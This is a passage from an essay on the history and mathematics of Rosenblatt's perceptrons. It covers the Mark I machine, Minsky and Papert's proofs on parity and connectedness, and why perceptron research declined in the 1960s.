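The theorem applies only if a solution exists. Rosenblatt showed that one always exists for a machine with one association unit for every possible image, where each unit responds only to its own image and its weight records the answer. Nagy (2011) notes that this requires at least three layers of units, because sensors wired directly to the response unit cannot produce every classification. But a retina of 400 on/off sensors has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, about 1 followed by 120 zeros, and Rosenblatt called his construction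 uneconomical and of little practical interest. He also proved that whenever the images outnumber the association units, the machine cannot learn every classification. The theorem also does not guarantee correct answers for images outside the training set, which a recognition machine needs to classify.

### The demonstration of July 1958

The public heard about perceptrons before this theorem existed. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* dates the first demonstration to 7 July 1958, at the US Weather Bureau in Washington. There was no perceptron machine yet, so a five-ton IBM 704 computer simulated one. The researchers showed it cards with a square on the left or right. After training, it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials.

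The machine learned to tell left from right without a programmer writing a rule for it. The task tested whether it could learn where the light fell, not whether it could recognize a square, since every card had a square on it. A single threshold unit could do the task without any association units if every sensor on the left had a weight of +1 and every sensor on the right had a weight of −1. Such a unit would give the same answer for a circle or a smudge in the same place.

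Rosenblatt expected perceptrons to distinguish shapes. In the summer of 1958, he published *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* in his laboratory's magazine, with predictions for a perceptron that had 100 association units for each of two answers. He predicted that after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, it would be right 92% of the time on a shape it had seen and 85% of the time on a new one. He calculated these percentages from theory, although he wrote that simulations had confirmed all the theory's main predictions.

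The newspapers went much further. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a New York Times headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, announced a "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy", since the Office of Naval Research (ONR) was funding the work. In 1962 Rosenblatt complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He listed the coverage and the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports among the reasons other scientists reacted badly to his research.

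Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, a book of poems and biography, write that it is not clear who oversold the perceptron. Rosenblatt certainly contributed. He began his magazine article by promising a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and he anticipated automatic translators and robot passengers on spacecraft. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying that brains could be built that were "conscious of their existence". But he also warned readers in his own article not to expect practical applications soon. When a New Yorker writer asked him that December what a perceptron could not do, he named love, hope and despair.

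In a 1958 article, Rosenblatt announced a proof that one type of perceptron would learn without a trainer, sorting any environment into meaningful classes by itself. By 1962 he was reporting that simple perceptrons that reinforced their own responses reached useful results only under exceptional conditions.

### The Mark I

Rosenblatt's group built a physical perceptron, the Mark I, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo in the late 1950s. It had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), which draws on the operators' manual, describes a slide projector that cast letters and simple shapes onto a 20-by-20 grid of photocells. Each association unit could take signals from up to 40 photocells. The weights were potentiometers, adjustable resistors like those in volume knobs, and electric motors turned them during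 learning.

The machine filled a room. According to Olazaran, Rosenblatt worried that a machine with many thousands of these motor-driven weights would be impractically large, and he encouraged other engineers to look for something smaller to replace them.

Letters were a harder test than the squares of 1958. The Mark I learned to identify eight block letters in different places across much of its retina. It also learned all 26 letters, as long as each stayed in one position. Rosenblatt's group gave each letter its own on-off pattern across five response units. Rosenblatt wrote that this task was about the limit of the machine's capacity. When the group tried to teach it the alphabet in two typefaces at once, it never got more than about 85% right, and he warned that at this level of difficulty, moving a letter from its learned position would probably ruin the response.

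### The limits Rosenblatt listed

The trouble with moving letters follows from the way the machine generalises. If all the weights start at 0, each one is the sum of the corrections it has received. The total signal for a new image is therefore

signal = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + gₙaₙ

where aⱼ is the net correction the machine received on training image j, and gⱼ is the number of association units that respond both to image j and to the new image. Each training image in effect votes on the new one, and its vote counts for more the more units the two images share.

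Images that light many of the same sensors share many association units. A square in one corner of the retina may therefore share more units with a circle in the same corner than with a square in the opposite corner. Olazaran notes that the machine classified images by their overlap on the retina, not by geometrical similarity. Rosenblatt wrote that a perceptron trained on circles and triangles in the upper half of its retina would be unable to tell them apart in the lower half.

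The predictions about squares and circles are compatible with this limit, because with 100 squares scattered over the retina, a new square will probably lie close to one the machine was trained on. The neurologist Jack Cowan, quoted by Triple Ampersand, recalled Rosenblatt claiming that an early perceptron could tell a circle from a triangle, but Cowan said that "you couldn't do things like that". Both were partly right. The machine could separate the two sets of images if the examples covered the retina densely enough, but it did not learn a general concept of a triangle that would apply elsewhere.

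In *Principles of Neurodynamics* Rosenblatt set out five deficiencies of the three-layer perceptron:

- It might need to be excessively large.
- It might take too long to learn.
- It depended too much on a trainer who already knew the right answers.
- It generalised poorly to new images.
- It was poor at separating a complex scene into its essential parts.

He thought training took so long mainly because perceptrons generalised poorly, so the trainer had to show them examples in every position. He attributed their excessive size mainly to their inability to separate parts, and illustrated this with the task of adding up a million digits. A three-layer perceptron would need to represent every possible sequence of a million digits, while a machine that added one digit at a time to a running total would need only about 100 million states. Similarly, a sentence is easier to recognise after dividing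 it into words.

Rosenblatt thought that adding layers, or connections within a layer, could fix most of the problems on the list. Objects in the real world stay in view and move, so successive images usually show the same thing. He analysed four-layer perceptrons whose earlier connections changed in response to such sequences, and found that they could learn to treat an object's successive positions as similar. This would reduce the training time and the need for a trainer.

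Rosenblatt had no answer for the separation of parts, which included telling a figure from its background and recognising relations between objects. He called it the least understood of the current problems. He suspected that signals would have to travel backwards through the network to direct its attention, but left this for future study. Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, also depends on relations between parts, and Minsky and Papert later made it a central example in their proofs.

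### Why earlier layers were hard to train

The connections from a perceptron's retina to its association units were fixed and mostly random, so the features it could use were largely a matter of chance. Rosenblatt expected a considerable improvement if these connections could also change through learning. A machine might then develop the features a task required, instead of needing a huge number of random ones.

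The learning rule gives no way to do this. It uses t − o, the difference between the correct answer and the machine's output. A trainer knows the correct answer for the response unit, but nobody knows what any particular association unit should have done. If the machine wrongly outputs 0 for an image, switching on a unit with a positive weight or switching off one with a negative weight might help. Many combinations of these changes would correct the answer for that image but spoil the answers for others.

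Threshold units make the problem worse because a small change in an early weight usually does not switch the association unit on or off. The output then stays the same, so there is no sign that the change was in the right direction. Nils Nilsson, who worked on a similar machine at the Stanford Research Institute, recalled in a passage quoted by Liu that changing the weights in more than one layer was "what stymied us all".

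Rosenblatt also proved that some reasonable-looking procedures could fail completely. He required that the correction to an association unit depend only on what was happening at that unit and the units it connected to. He described a network with two sensors, two association units and two response units, in which each sensor should switch on a different response unit. If all the weights start out equal, the two association units behave alike, so any deterministic rule gives them the same corrections and they never learn to respond differently. Rosenblatt concluded that the procedure had to involve chance. Geoffrey Hinton, a later network researcher quoted by Liu, pointed out that starting from unequal random weights also solves the problem.

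### Back-propagating error correction in 1962

Rosenblatt called his solution the "back-propagating error correction procedure". It first adjusts the weights to the response units by the ordinary rule. If that does not correct the mistake, it assigns errors to the association units by chance:

1. If an association unit is on and its weight is pushing a response unit towards the wrong answer, the procedure marks the unit to be turned off, with probability p₁.
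2. If the unit is off but would have helped had it been on, the procedure marks it to be turned on, with probability p₂.
3. If the unit is off and its weight is zero or has the wrong sign, the procedure still marks it to be turned on, with a smaller probability p₃. This keeps units from dropping out permanently.

The learning procedure then raises or lowers the weights of each marked unit's active incoming connections by a fixed amount, as it would for a response unit that gave the wrong output.

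Dreyfus and Dreyfus credit Rosenblatt with a proof that this procedure converges. He did prove this, but the guarantee is weak: if a solution exists and the weights to the response units stay within fixed limits, the procedure will find a solution in finite time with probability 1. He argued that random changes to the earlier connections will repeatedly produce arrangements for which a solution exists, and that the network will eventually stay in one long enough for the ordinary rule to finish. Rosenblatt wrote that one step of the proof was plausible but still unproved for weights without limits.

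The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long the search will take. Rosenblatt pointed out that changing every weight at random would eventually reach a solution too, if all the weights were bounded. Only experiments could show that his procedure was better than blind search, and the experiments were small. His colleague Carl Kesler simulated perceptrons learning to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Letting the earlier connections learn clearly improved performance in networks with 20 association units and 50 connections to each, but made little difference with only four connections to each unit. When the probabilities were too high and the threshold was low, the features kept changing before the response unit could learn to use them, which slowed learning.

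Like Rosenblatt's procedure, modern backpropagation sends information about errors from the output towards the input, but it calculates the weight changes that Rosenblatt left to chance. Its units respond smoothly, so a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The method uses calculus to work out how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error, and then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Rosenblatt's procedure used only the signs of the errors and weights, and it could not measure how much an earlier weight had contributed to a mistake. Dobson and Mosteirin write that researchers in the 1980s "rediscovered and made practical" his conception. That is fair to the idea of passing errors backwards, but his procedure lacked the calculation that made training practical.

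## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons?

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that a perceptron will find weights for a task if suitable weights exist, but it does not show which tasks have them. Minsky and Papert (1967) wrote in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question. They gave their first answers in that paper and a fuller account in their book two years later. Their theorems limit what a perceptron can do with any choice of weights, so better training cannot overcome those limits.

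### Predicates and order

Let the retina be a set of n points, each on or off, and let a figure X be the set of points that are on. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no property of figures, such as being a circle. Its value is 1 for figures that have the property and 0 for all others.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, divide the computation of a predicate into two stages. A set of *partial predicates* φ₁, φ₂, … examine the figure, and each gives a 1 or a 0. They correspond to Rosenblatt's association units. The machine then takes a weighted vote and answers "yes" if

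w₁φ₁(X) + w₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

Minsky and Papert limited how many points each partial predicate can depend on. Without a limit, a single partial predicate could compute the whole answer, and the vote would be unnecessary. The *order* of a predicate is the smallest number k for which some perceptron computes it using partial predicates that each depend on at most k points. The definition is otherwise permissive. The points can lie anywhere on the retina, and the perceptron can use any number of partial predicates, any function of the k points and weights of any size.

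For example, "exactly M points are on" has order 2. Give each single point a weight of 2M − 1. Give each pair of points a weight of −2, which counts only when both are on. A figure with s active points contains s(s − 1)/2 such pairs, so the vote is

(2M − 1)s − s(s − 1) = M² − (s − M)²

This reaches M² only when s equals M, so a threshold just below M² picks out the right figures.

Convexity has an order of at most 3. A figure is convex exactly when no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and a separate partial predicate can check each pair of points and their midpoint. Checks of only three points each can therefore determine a property of the whole figure.

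### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Suppose a single threshold unit, wired directly to the inputs, computed it with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. Each possible input sets a condition:

1. Neither input is on, so the answer must be 0: 0 ≤ θ
2. Only the first is on, so the answer must be 1: w₁ > θ
3. Only the second is on, so the answer must be 1: w₂ > θ
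4. Both are on, so the answer must be 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Adding conditions 1 and 4 gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no such unit exists.

People who studied threshold units already knew that a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or. In 1967 Minsky and Papert proved the same limit for the opposite function, "both inputs are alike", and called it "a simple, almost trivial example" that would introduce their method. Many accounts nevertheless treat the exclusive-or limit as their book's great discovery. A set of lecture notes, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, lists it first among the book's results, alongside the false conclusion that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or.

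Rosenblatt's machines could compute exclusive-or. Suppose one association unit outputs b, which is 1 only when both inputs are on, and two others pass on x₁ and x₂ unchanged. Then x₁ + x₂ − 2b is greater than 0 exactly when one input is on. Exclusive-or has order 2, and association units in the Mark I could take input from many more than two points. The lecture notes wrongly describe these units as taking input from one point each, which would have made exclusive-or impossible.

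### The group invariance theorem

Minsky and Papert used symmetry because a retina of hundreds of points produces too many inequalities to write out and combine. Exclusive-or can be used to illustrate their method.

Swapping the two inputs does not change their exclusive-or, so if the weights w₁ and w₂ computed it, the same weights in reverse order would too. So would the average of the two settings, which gives both inputs the weight v = (w₁ + w₂)/2. The vote would then be vs, where s is the number of inputs that are on. It would have to be at or below θ when s is 0, above θ when s is 1, and at or below θ when s is 2. This is impossible because vs is linear in s, so it cannot rise above θ and then fall back.

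The *group invariance theorem* extends the argument to any symmetry. Take a group of rearrangements of the retina's points, meaning a set that includes the reverse of every rearrangement in it and the result of doing any two in succession. Suppose that:

- none of the rearrangements changes whether a figure has the property, and
- each rearrangement turns every partial predicate into one that the machine also has.

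If some set of weights computes the property, then so does a set that gives the same weight to any two partial predicates that the rearrangements turn into each other.

The proof uses the same averaging. If a figure has the property, so do all its rearranged copies, and the weighted sum for each copy is above θ. The average of these sums is therefore also above θ, and in that average each partial predicate has the mean weight of its class. If a figure lacks the property, the sum for every copy is at or below θ, and so is the average.

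### Parity

A figure has odd parity if an odd number of its points are on. Rearranging the points doesn't change the parity, so the theorem applies with all possible rearrangements.

The proof also uses *masks*, which are partial predicates that give 1 when every point in some chosen set is on. Any function of k points is a weighted sum of masks on those points. For example, "x₁ is on and x₂ is off" equals x₁ − x₁x₂. A perceptron can therefore use masks alone without raising its order.

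Suppose a perceptron computes parity on n points using masks of at most k points.

1. Rearrangements can turn any mask into any other of the same size, so all masks of size j can share one weight, vⱼ.
2. If s points are on, the number of masks of size j that give 1 is the number of ways to choose j points from s. This is s(s − 1)…(s − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial of degree j in s.
3. The vote minus the threshold is therefore a polynomial P(s) of degree at most k.
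4. P(s) must be positive when s is odd, and zero or negative when s is even. Raising the threshold very slightly makes the even values strictly negative and leaves the odd ones positive, so P changes sign n times as s goes from 0 to n.
5. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k is at least n.

Parity on n points therefore has order n, and at least one partial predicate must depend on every point of the retina. No association unit in the Mark I took input from more than a tenth of its retina, so the machine could not have computed parity over the whole retina with any choice of weights or any number of such units.

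*Minsky and Papert's Analysis* also contains a quicker argument. If a partial predicate ignores some point, switching that point on or off pairs every odd figure with an even one without changing the predicate's value. Its total over all odd figures therefore equals its total over all even ones. If every partial predicate ignores at least one point, the votes for odd figures must add up to the same total as the votes for even figures. This is impossible, because there are equally many odd and even figures and every odd figure needs a higher vote than any even one. At least one partial predicate must therefore depend on every point. This proof relies on a special feature of parity, whereas the averaging method also works for properties with less symmetry.

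Detecting whether the number of dots is odd had little practical use, but Minsky and Papert chose this property, called parity, partly because they could use it to analyse more important ones, including connectedness.

### How large the weights become

Allowing masks of every size makes parity possible, but the weights become enormous. Suppose the vote must be above 2 for odd figures and below 0 for even ones, so that small errors do not change the answer. If vⱼ is the average weight of masks of size j, a figure with one active point requires v₁ > 2. A figure with two requires v₂ + 2v₁ < 0, so v₂ is below −4. A figure with three requires v₃ + 3v₂ + 3v₁ > 2, so v₃ is above 8. Minsky and Papert proved that, in general, |vⱼ| must be larger than 2ʲ.

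The largest weight is over a million on a retina of 20 points and has at least 121 digits on a retina of 400. Minsky and Papert concluded that beyond about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the whole range of weights for such a predicate. The Mark I's motor-driven resistors were devices of this kind.

Learning these weights would take correspondingly long. Only the figure with every point on activates the largest mask, and Minsky and Papert calculated that a machine would have to be shown this figure at least 2ⁿ times. The convergence theorem still holds, but they pointed out that a real machine has a finite number of settings, so trying them all would also find a solution eventually. They thought the useful question was how much faster a perceptron learned than a machine that tried every setting.

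### Connectedness

A figure is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path through adjacent points of the figure. Minsky and Papert began with perceptrons whose partial predicates each depend on only a small patch of the retina. They used four figures to prove that these perceptrons cannot determine whether a figure is connected.

The figures can consist of three long parallel lines. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go to the same outer line, the other outer line is cut off, so the figure is connected only when one stroke goes to the top line and the other to the bottom.

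If the lines are long enough, no partial predicate covers both ends. With both strokes at the top, the figure is disconnected, so the weighted sum is at or below θ. Moving either stroke alone to the bottom connects the figure, so it must raise the sum above θ. Since no partial predicate covers both changes, moving both strokes raises the sum by the two increases added together. The sum is again above θ, but the figure is now disconnected, so the perceptron misclassifies it. The exclusive-or proof uses the same argument.

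It does not cover partial predicates that can look at k widely separated points. For these, Minsky and Papert drew a block of 2m + 1 rows, with 4m² squares in each. They filled in every odd-numbered row and allowed any pattern in the m even-numbered rows. The figure is connected exactly when each even-numbered row has at least one filled square to join the full rows above and below.

Rearranging the squares within an even-numbered row makes no difference to this. By the group invariance theorem, the vote minus the threshold therefore reduces to a polynomial Q of degree at most k in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of active squares in the m even-numbered rows. Q must be positive when all these numbers are positive and must not be positive when any of them is 0. Now choose the numbers by the formula

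xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))²

and let t run through 0, 1, 2, …, 2m. When t is odd, one of the xᵢ is 0, so Q is not positive. When t is even, all of them are positive, so Q is positive. Q therefore changes sign 2m times. Its degree in t is at most 2k, so k must be at least m. A large enough retina has room for any value of m, so no fixed order is enough for connectedness.

This proof shows only that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points, but Minsky and Papert soon raised this to the square root. The mathematician Jan Mycielski reviewed the book for the American Mathematical Society in *Perceptrons, An Introduction to Computational Geometry* (1972). He explained that on a square grid, the square-root result means the order grows at least in proportion to the length of a side, and added that nobody yet knew whether it grew in proportion to the total number of points.

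The known bound is higher for a retina whose opposite edges join up. Minsky and Papert say that on a 100-by-100 retina of this kind, some partial predicates must depend on "many hundreds of points". There are so many possible predicates of that size that a random sample, like those used in Rosenblatt's machines, would be very unlikely to contain the right ones.

An ordinary computer program needs very little memory to tell whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert described one that scans the picture and traces the boundary of each piece it meets to check whether it has already reached that piece. For figures with reasonably regular boundaries, it stores only two positions at a time, or about 27 bits on a 100-by-100 grid. Parity requires even less memory, since a program can go through the points one by one and store only whether the count so far is odd. Minsky and Papert suspected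 that connectedness was hard for perceptrons because it required a sequence of steps, each depending on the last, while a perceptron makes all its observations independently.

### Combining two easy properties

Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron may easily detect each of two properties but not whether a figure has both. Their example uses three separate regions of the retina, A, B and C, which contain a, b and c active points. A single threshold unit can decide whether a > c, with weights of +1 for points in A and −1 for points in C. Another can decide whether b > c. Both properties have order 1, but the order of "a > c and b > c" grows without limit as the regions grow. The same is true of "a > c or b > c".

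Averaging over rearrangements within each region turns the vote into a polynomial in a, b and c. If the order stayed below some fixed limit for regions of every size, there would be a polynomial f(u, v) in the differences u = a − c and v = b − c that was not identically zero. It would never be negative when u and v were both positive, and never be positive otherwise.

When v is fixed and u is very large in either direction, the highest power of u determines the sign of f. If that power is even, f has the same sign at both extremes of u, so for some positive v it is positive even where u is far below 0. If the power is odd, f has opposite signs at the two extremes, so for some negative v it is positive at one of them. The conditions on f rule out both results.

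Papert later described this theorem in *One AI or Many?* as a warning about networks that handle several tasks at once, because a combined task can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. For perceptrons, this means that an engineer with good detectors for two properties cannot count on a similar machine to detect both. But the theorem gives no rate of growth, so it does not show how badly a machine of a given size would do. It also depends on the machine deciding with a single vote.

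### Gamba machines and the "sterile" extension

Minsky and Papert knew that adding another layer of threshold units removed some of these difficulties. A. Gamba had built machines in which each partial predicate was a threshold unit that could take input from the whole retina. These machines would now be called networks with one hidden layer.

A Gamba machine can compute parity with n hidden units. The first comes on if more than 0 points are active, the next if more than 1 are, and so on up to n − 1. The output unit gives them weights that alternate between +1 and −1. If s points are active, the first s units come on, and their weights add up to 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. The enormous weights in the earlier theorem therefore resulted from using masks. The "and" problem is simpler still. One hidden unit checks whether a > c, another checks whether b > c, and the output unit comes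 on only if both do.

Minsky and Papert presented both constructions and conceded that these might suggest that Gamba machines escaped the other limits too, but they were "quite certain" that this was misleading. They conjectured that a Gamba machine for connectedness would need nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves that fit on the retina, but they had no proof. The idea of order is no help when each hidden unit can take input from every point, and they had not found a way to average the weights inside the hidden units. They wrote of some restricted versions of the machine, "We have no characterization of what they can do."

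In the last chapter of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert extended this doubt to networks with many layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to such networks. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was "sterile", though they considered testing this judgment an important research problem. Their theorems about order don't support it, because they apply only to machines whose detectors each depend on a limited number of points.

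In *The problem with perceptrons*, from an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky said that a network without loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture. He called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome this limitation. However, the 1969 theorems do not establish the limitation for networks with several layers of adjustable weights.

Mycielski admired the book but disagreed with Minsky and Papert's hostility to general-purpose learning mechanisms. He accepted that perceptrons could express only rather special properties, but he knew of no law, like those of thermodynamics, that ruled out a large mechanism with a simple description and human intelligence.

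### Block's reply and Papert's defence

The mathematician H. D. Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt at Cornell, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970. The online essay *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* reports that Block praised the book's "mathematical virtuosity" but objected that it studied "a severely limited class of machines" from a viewpoint foreign to Rosenblatt's. He called the title "seriously misleading" for anyone who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general.

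Block was right about the name. Rosenblatt's 1962 book covered perceptrons with additional layers, connections within a layer and signals travelling backwards. Minsky and Papert's theorems about order do not apply to these designs as a class, but a reader who knew only the title of their book, *Perceptrons*, could easily think they did.

But the limited class included the machines that Rosenblatt's group had studied most. Minsky and Papert counted the group's random perceptrons among those of restricted order, and they allowed more than Rosenblatt had by letting each partial predicate be any function of its input points. The theorems made precise some of the deficiencies that Rosenblatt had already listed, and his hope that more layers would overcome them still rested on a few small experiments.

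Papert, who admitted that there was some hostility behind the book, defended it in 1988 on different grounds. He wrote in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of it consisted of "pro-perceptron" findings about surprising things that perceptrons can do. The results on order do include many successes:

| Property of a figure on a retina of n points | Order |
|---|---|
| More than M points are on | 1 |
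| Exactly M points are on | 2 |
| A single solid convex figure | At most 3 |
| A solid rectangle lined up with the grid | At most 3 |
| The outline of a hollow square | 3 |
| The outline of a complete circle | At most 4 |
| Connected | At least proportional to √n |
| An odd number of points are on | n |

A perceptron of limited order cannot recognise connectedness, but it can compute the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. It adds 1 for each active square, subtracts 1 for each pair of active squares that share an edge, and adds 1 for each two-by-two block of active squares. The total is 1 for a solid square and 0 for a square ring. Mycielski reports a theorem by Michael Paterson that if the perceptron's answer must stay the same when the figure is stretched or bent, it can depend only on this difference between pieces and holes. Such a perceptron therefore cannot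 distinguish one solid piece from two pieces with a hole in one of them, since both give 1.

Papert was right that the book did more than list failures, and right to complain about readers who took it as proof that all neural networks were useless. But "pro-perceptron" makes the positive results sound more encouraging than he and Minsky did at the time. In 1967 they warned that recognition at low order was often a "trick" that did not generalise, needed huge numbers of partial predicates and could fail with any noise. A machine using their method to test convexity on a 100-by-100 retina would have to check about 12.5 million pairs of points, and one missing point in the middle of a figure would change the answer.

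## Why did perceptron research collapse in the 1960s?

Two of the three main American groups working on perceptron-like machines, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and another at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), turned to other work in about 1965 or 1966, before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Only Rosenblatt, at Cornell, continued until his death in 1971. The book's publication therefore cannot explain why the first two groups left. But Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt in public since the late 1950s, and other researchers knew many of the book's arguments years before they could read the proofs.

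### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | ONR announces its support for the perceptron |
| About 1959 | Rosenblatt visits SRI and interests its engineers in perceptrons |
| April 1960 | The US Army begins paying for SRI's machine, Minos |
| Early 1960s | ARPA starts building up a few centres of symbolic AI |
| 1961 | Minsky criticises perceptrons in a survey of AI |
| About 1963 | Papert joins MIT, and he and Minsky begin their joint study |
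| About 1965 | Growth in US science funding slows, and Widrow turns to adaptive filters |
| January 1966 | The Army contract for Minos ends, and SRI moves to symbolic AI |
| 1967 | Minsky and Papert publish their first theorems |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1970 | The Mansfield Amendment restricts military research spending |
| July 1971 | Rosenblatt dies |

Most of these dates are documented in contracts and publications, but the dates of Rosenblatt's visit to SRI and Widrow's change of direction come from participants' recollections in 1989.

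### Widrow's group

Widrow was an electrical engineer whose basic device was the adaline, or "adaptive linear neuron". It was a single threshold unit with an output of +1 or −1. In 1959 he and his student Marcian Hoff devised a learning rule for it called least mean squares (LMS). The rule changes the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the unit's weighted sum and the correct answer. Several adalines connected to a fixed majority vote made a *madaline*.

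Olazaran describes how the group trained a madaline with five adalines. Suppose the correct answer is +1 but three of the five vote −1. Changing one vote is enough, so the procedure adjusts only the adaline that is closest to switching. The trainer can work out which adaline to adjust because the effect of each vote never changes. In 1962 W. C. Ridgway, another of Widrow's students, found that the procedure usually reached a solution if one existed. The group's largest madaline had 1,000 adjustable weights.

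Training became much harder once the second layer could learn too, because the effect of each first-layer unit then kept changing. In 1962 Widrow reported a partial solution, a procedure that changed as few first-layer units as possible and adjusted the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes gave the right output. It worked in experiments with three adalines feeding a fourth, but the group never found a general rule as dependable as LMS. Widrow said in 1989 that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this was probably why he stopped.

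The same learning rule was succeeding in other applications. Widrow's group connected an adaline without its threshold to a radio antenna, and it learned to reduce the antenna's sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines. By his account, Widrow was delighted by his work on these applications and frustrated by his work on multilayer networks, so he chose the applications. His publications fit this account, since his 1962 paper describes larger multilayer experiments in progress, and by 1967 he was publishing on antennas.

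Widrow thought that *Perceptrons* was good mathematics about machines much simpler than his own, and that its negative results were therefore "pretty much irrelevant". His group had gone beyond the machines in the theorems, but he had failed to train the more complicated ones, so his experience gave Minsky and Papert no reason to withdraw their doubts about multilayer networks.

### The Stanford Research Institute

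Rosenblatt came to SRI uninvited around 1959, looking for engineers who could build something smaller than the motor-driven weights of the Mark I. Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain worked on the problem, first with a small ONR grant and then with Army money. Their machine, Minos, stored its weights in magnetic cores. It had 6,600 of them, more than any other neural network machine of the period.

The SRI group wanted Minos to pick out particular features of an image, instead of using random connections as Rosenblatt had. Physiologists had recently found that cells early in a cat's visual system do something similar. A set of 100 lenses made 100 copies of each image, and each copy passed through a mask that detected one feature. The results went through the adjustable weights to 66 threshold units, which voted in fixed groups of eleven.

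In one test, the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, with five slightly shifted or rotated versions of each of 15 symbols. After 75 passes through the slides, the machine still made about five mistakes per pass, and then a projector fault ended the training. It had already seen these slides, and would have done worse on new ones. Brain and a colleague wrote in their 1966 report that overlapping figures remained a particular problem.

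The group had no way to train the second layer either. Nils Nilsson wrote in a 1965 book on learning machines that no efficient rules existed for adjusting every layer of a network. Rosen told Olazaran that this problem was "most critical" and that everyone knew about it. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nilsson later gave the lack of a training method as the main reason neural networks fell out of favour.

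Money was also running out at SRI, and Rosen recalled that each small improvement was taking more work than the last. Meanwhile, Larry Roberts of MIT had written a program that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of shapes. The program impressed Richard Duda and Peter Hart, the group's specialists in pattern recognition. SRI hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught the others LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements using a symbolic model of the room.

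Rosen said it took up to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. A background in neural networks could therefore count against an applicant, although ARPA did fund these researchers once they had changed their approach. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the change. His evidence is that Minsky had consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew Minos well, but this shows only that Minsky had the opportunity.

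### Rosenblatt's last years

In the later 1960s Rosenblatt divided his time among several projects. He studied whether learned behaviour could pass from one rat to another, worked on detecting planets around other stars by measuring starlight, and continued to simulate and build perceptrons.

The most ambitious was Tobermory, which Rosenblatt named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. Its equipment filled a large room. Richard O'Brien, who was head of biological sciences at Cornell, described Rosenblatt's hopes for the machine in a letter to Olazaran. Tobermory was meant to see, hear and speak. If a mouse ran across the room, it was supposed to announce that it saw a white object with a long tail, heard squeaking, and concluded that this must be a mouse.

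Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident on Chesapeake Bay on his 43rd birthday. Olazaran found little about his personal reaction to *Perceptrons*, and treats Block's 1970 review as the reply from Rosenblatt's group. Block questioned whether the tasks in the book mattered. People can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and they struggle to tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine that did better than people on these tasks would have suited his purpose less.

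This was a good defence of the perceptron as a brain model, but it was not much help to anyone who wanted a machine to separate overlapping symbols on a map, which people do easily. Block also wrote that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored", because the mathematics for analysing larger ones did not yet exist. Neither of the Stanford groups was studying perceptrons by then.

### The argument before the book

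Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people who attended their later conference debates remembered them as a spectator sport. In his 1961 survey, Minsky wrote that randomly connected perceptrons could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts", making the point about connectedness eight years before *Perceptrons*. In a review in the same volume of the journal, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and reported that nobody had found a general way to teach the intermediate units.

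Minsky and Papert gave talks and circulated drafts from about 1965, and published some of the proofs in a 1967 paper. Accounts differ on whether a clash over perceptrons at a workshop in Puerto Rico took place in 1966 or 1967. The proceedings of a pattern-recognition workshop at Dorado, Puerto Rico, give the date as October 1966, which favours the earlier year. The Army contract for Minos had already ended by either date.

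The early network researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that Minsky and Papert's criticism had affected the field by the mid-1960s. It may have made funders more doubtful and discouraged newcomers. But when Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson explained why they left, they talked about the training problem, the shortage of money and more rewarding work elsewhere.

### What happened to Rosenblatt's money

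Two former ONR officials told Olazaran about Rosenblatt's funding. Marvin Denicoff said that ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt tried to get larger sums from ARPA and the National Science Foundation, but failed. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that this happened "well before" the book. He thought Rosenblatt's work was traditional science that did not promise a large practical return.

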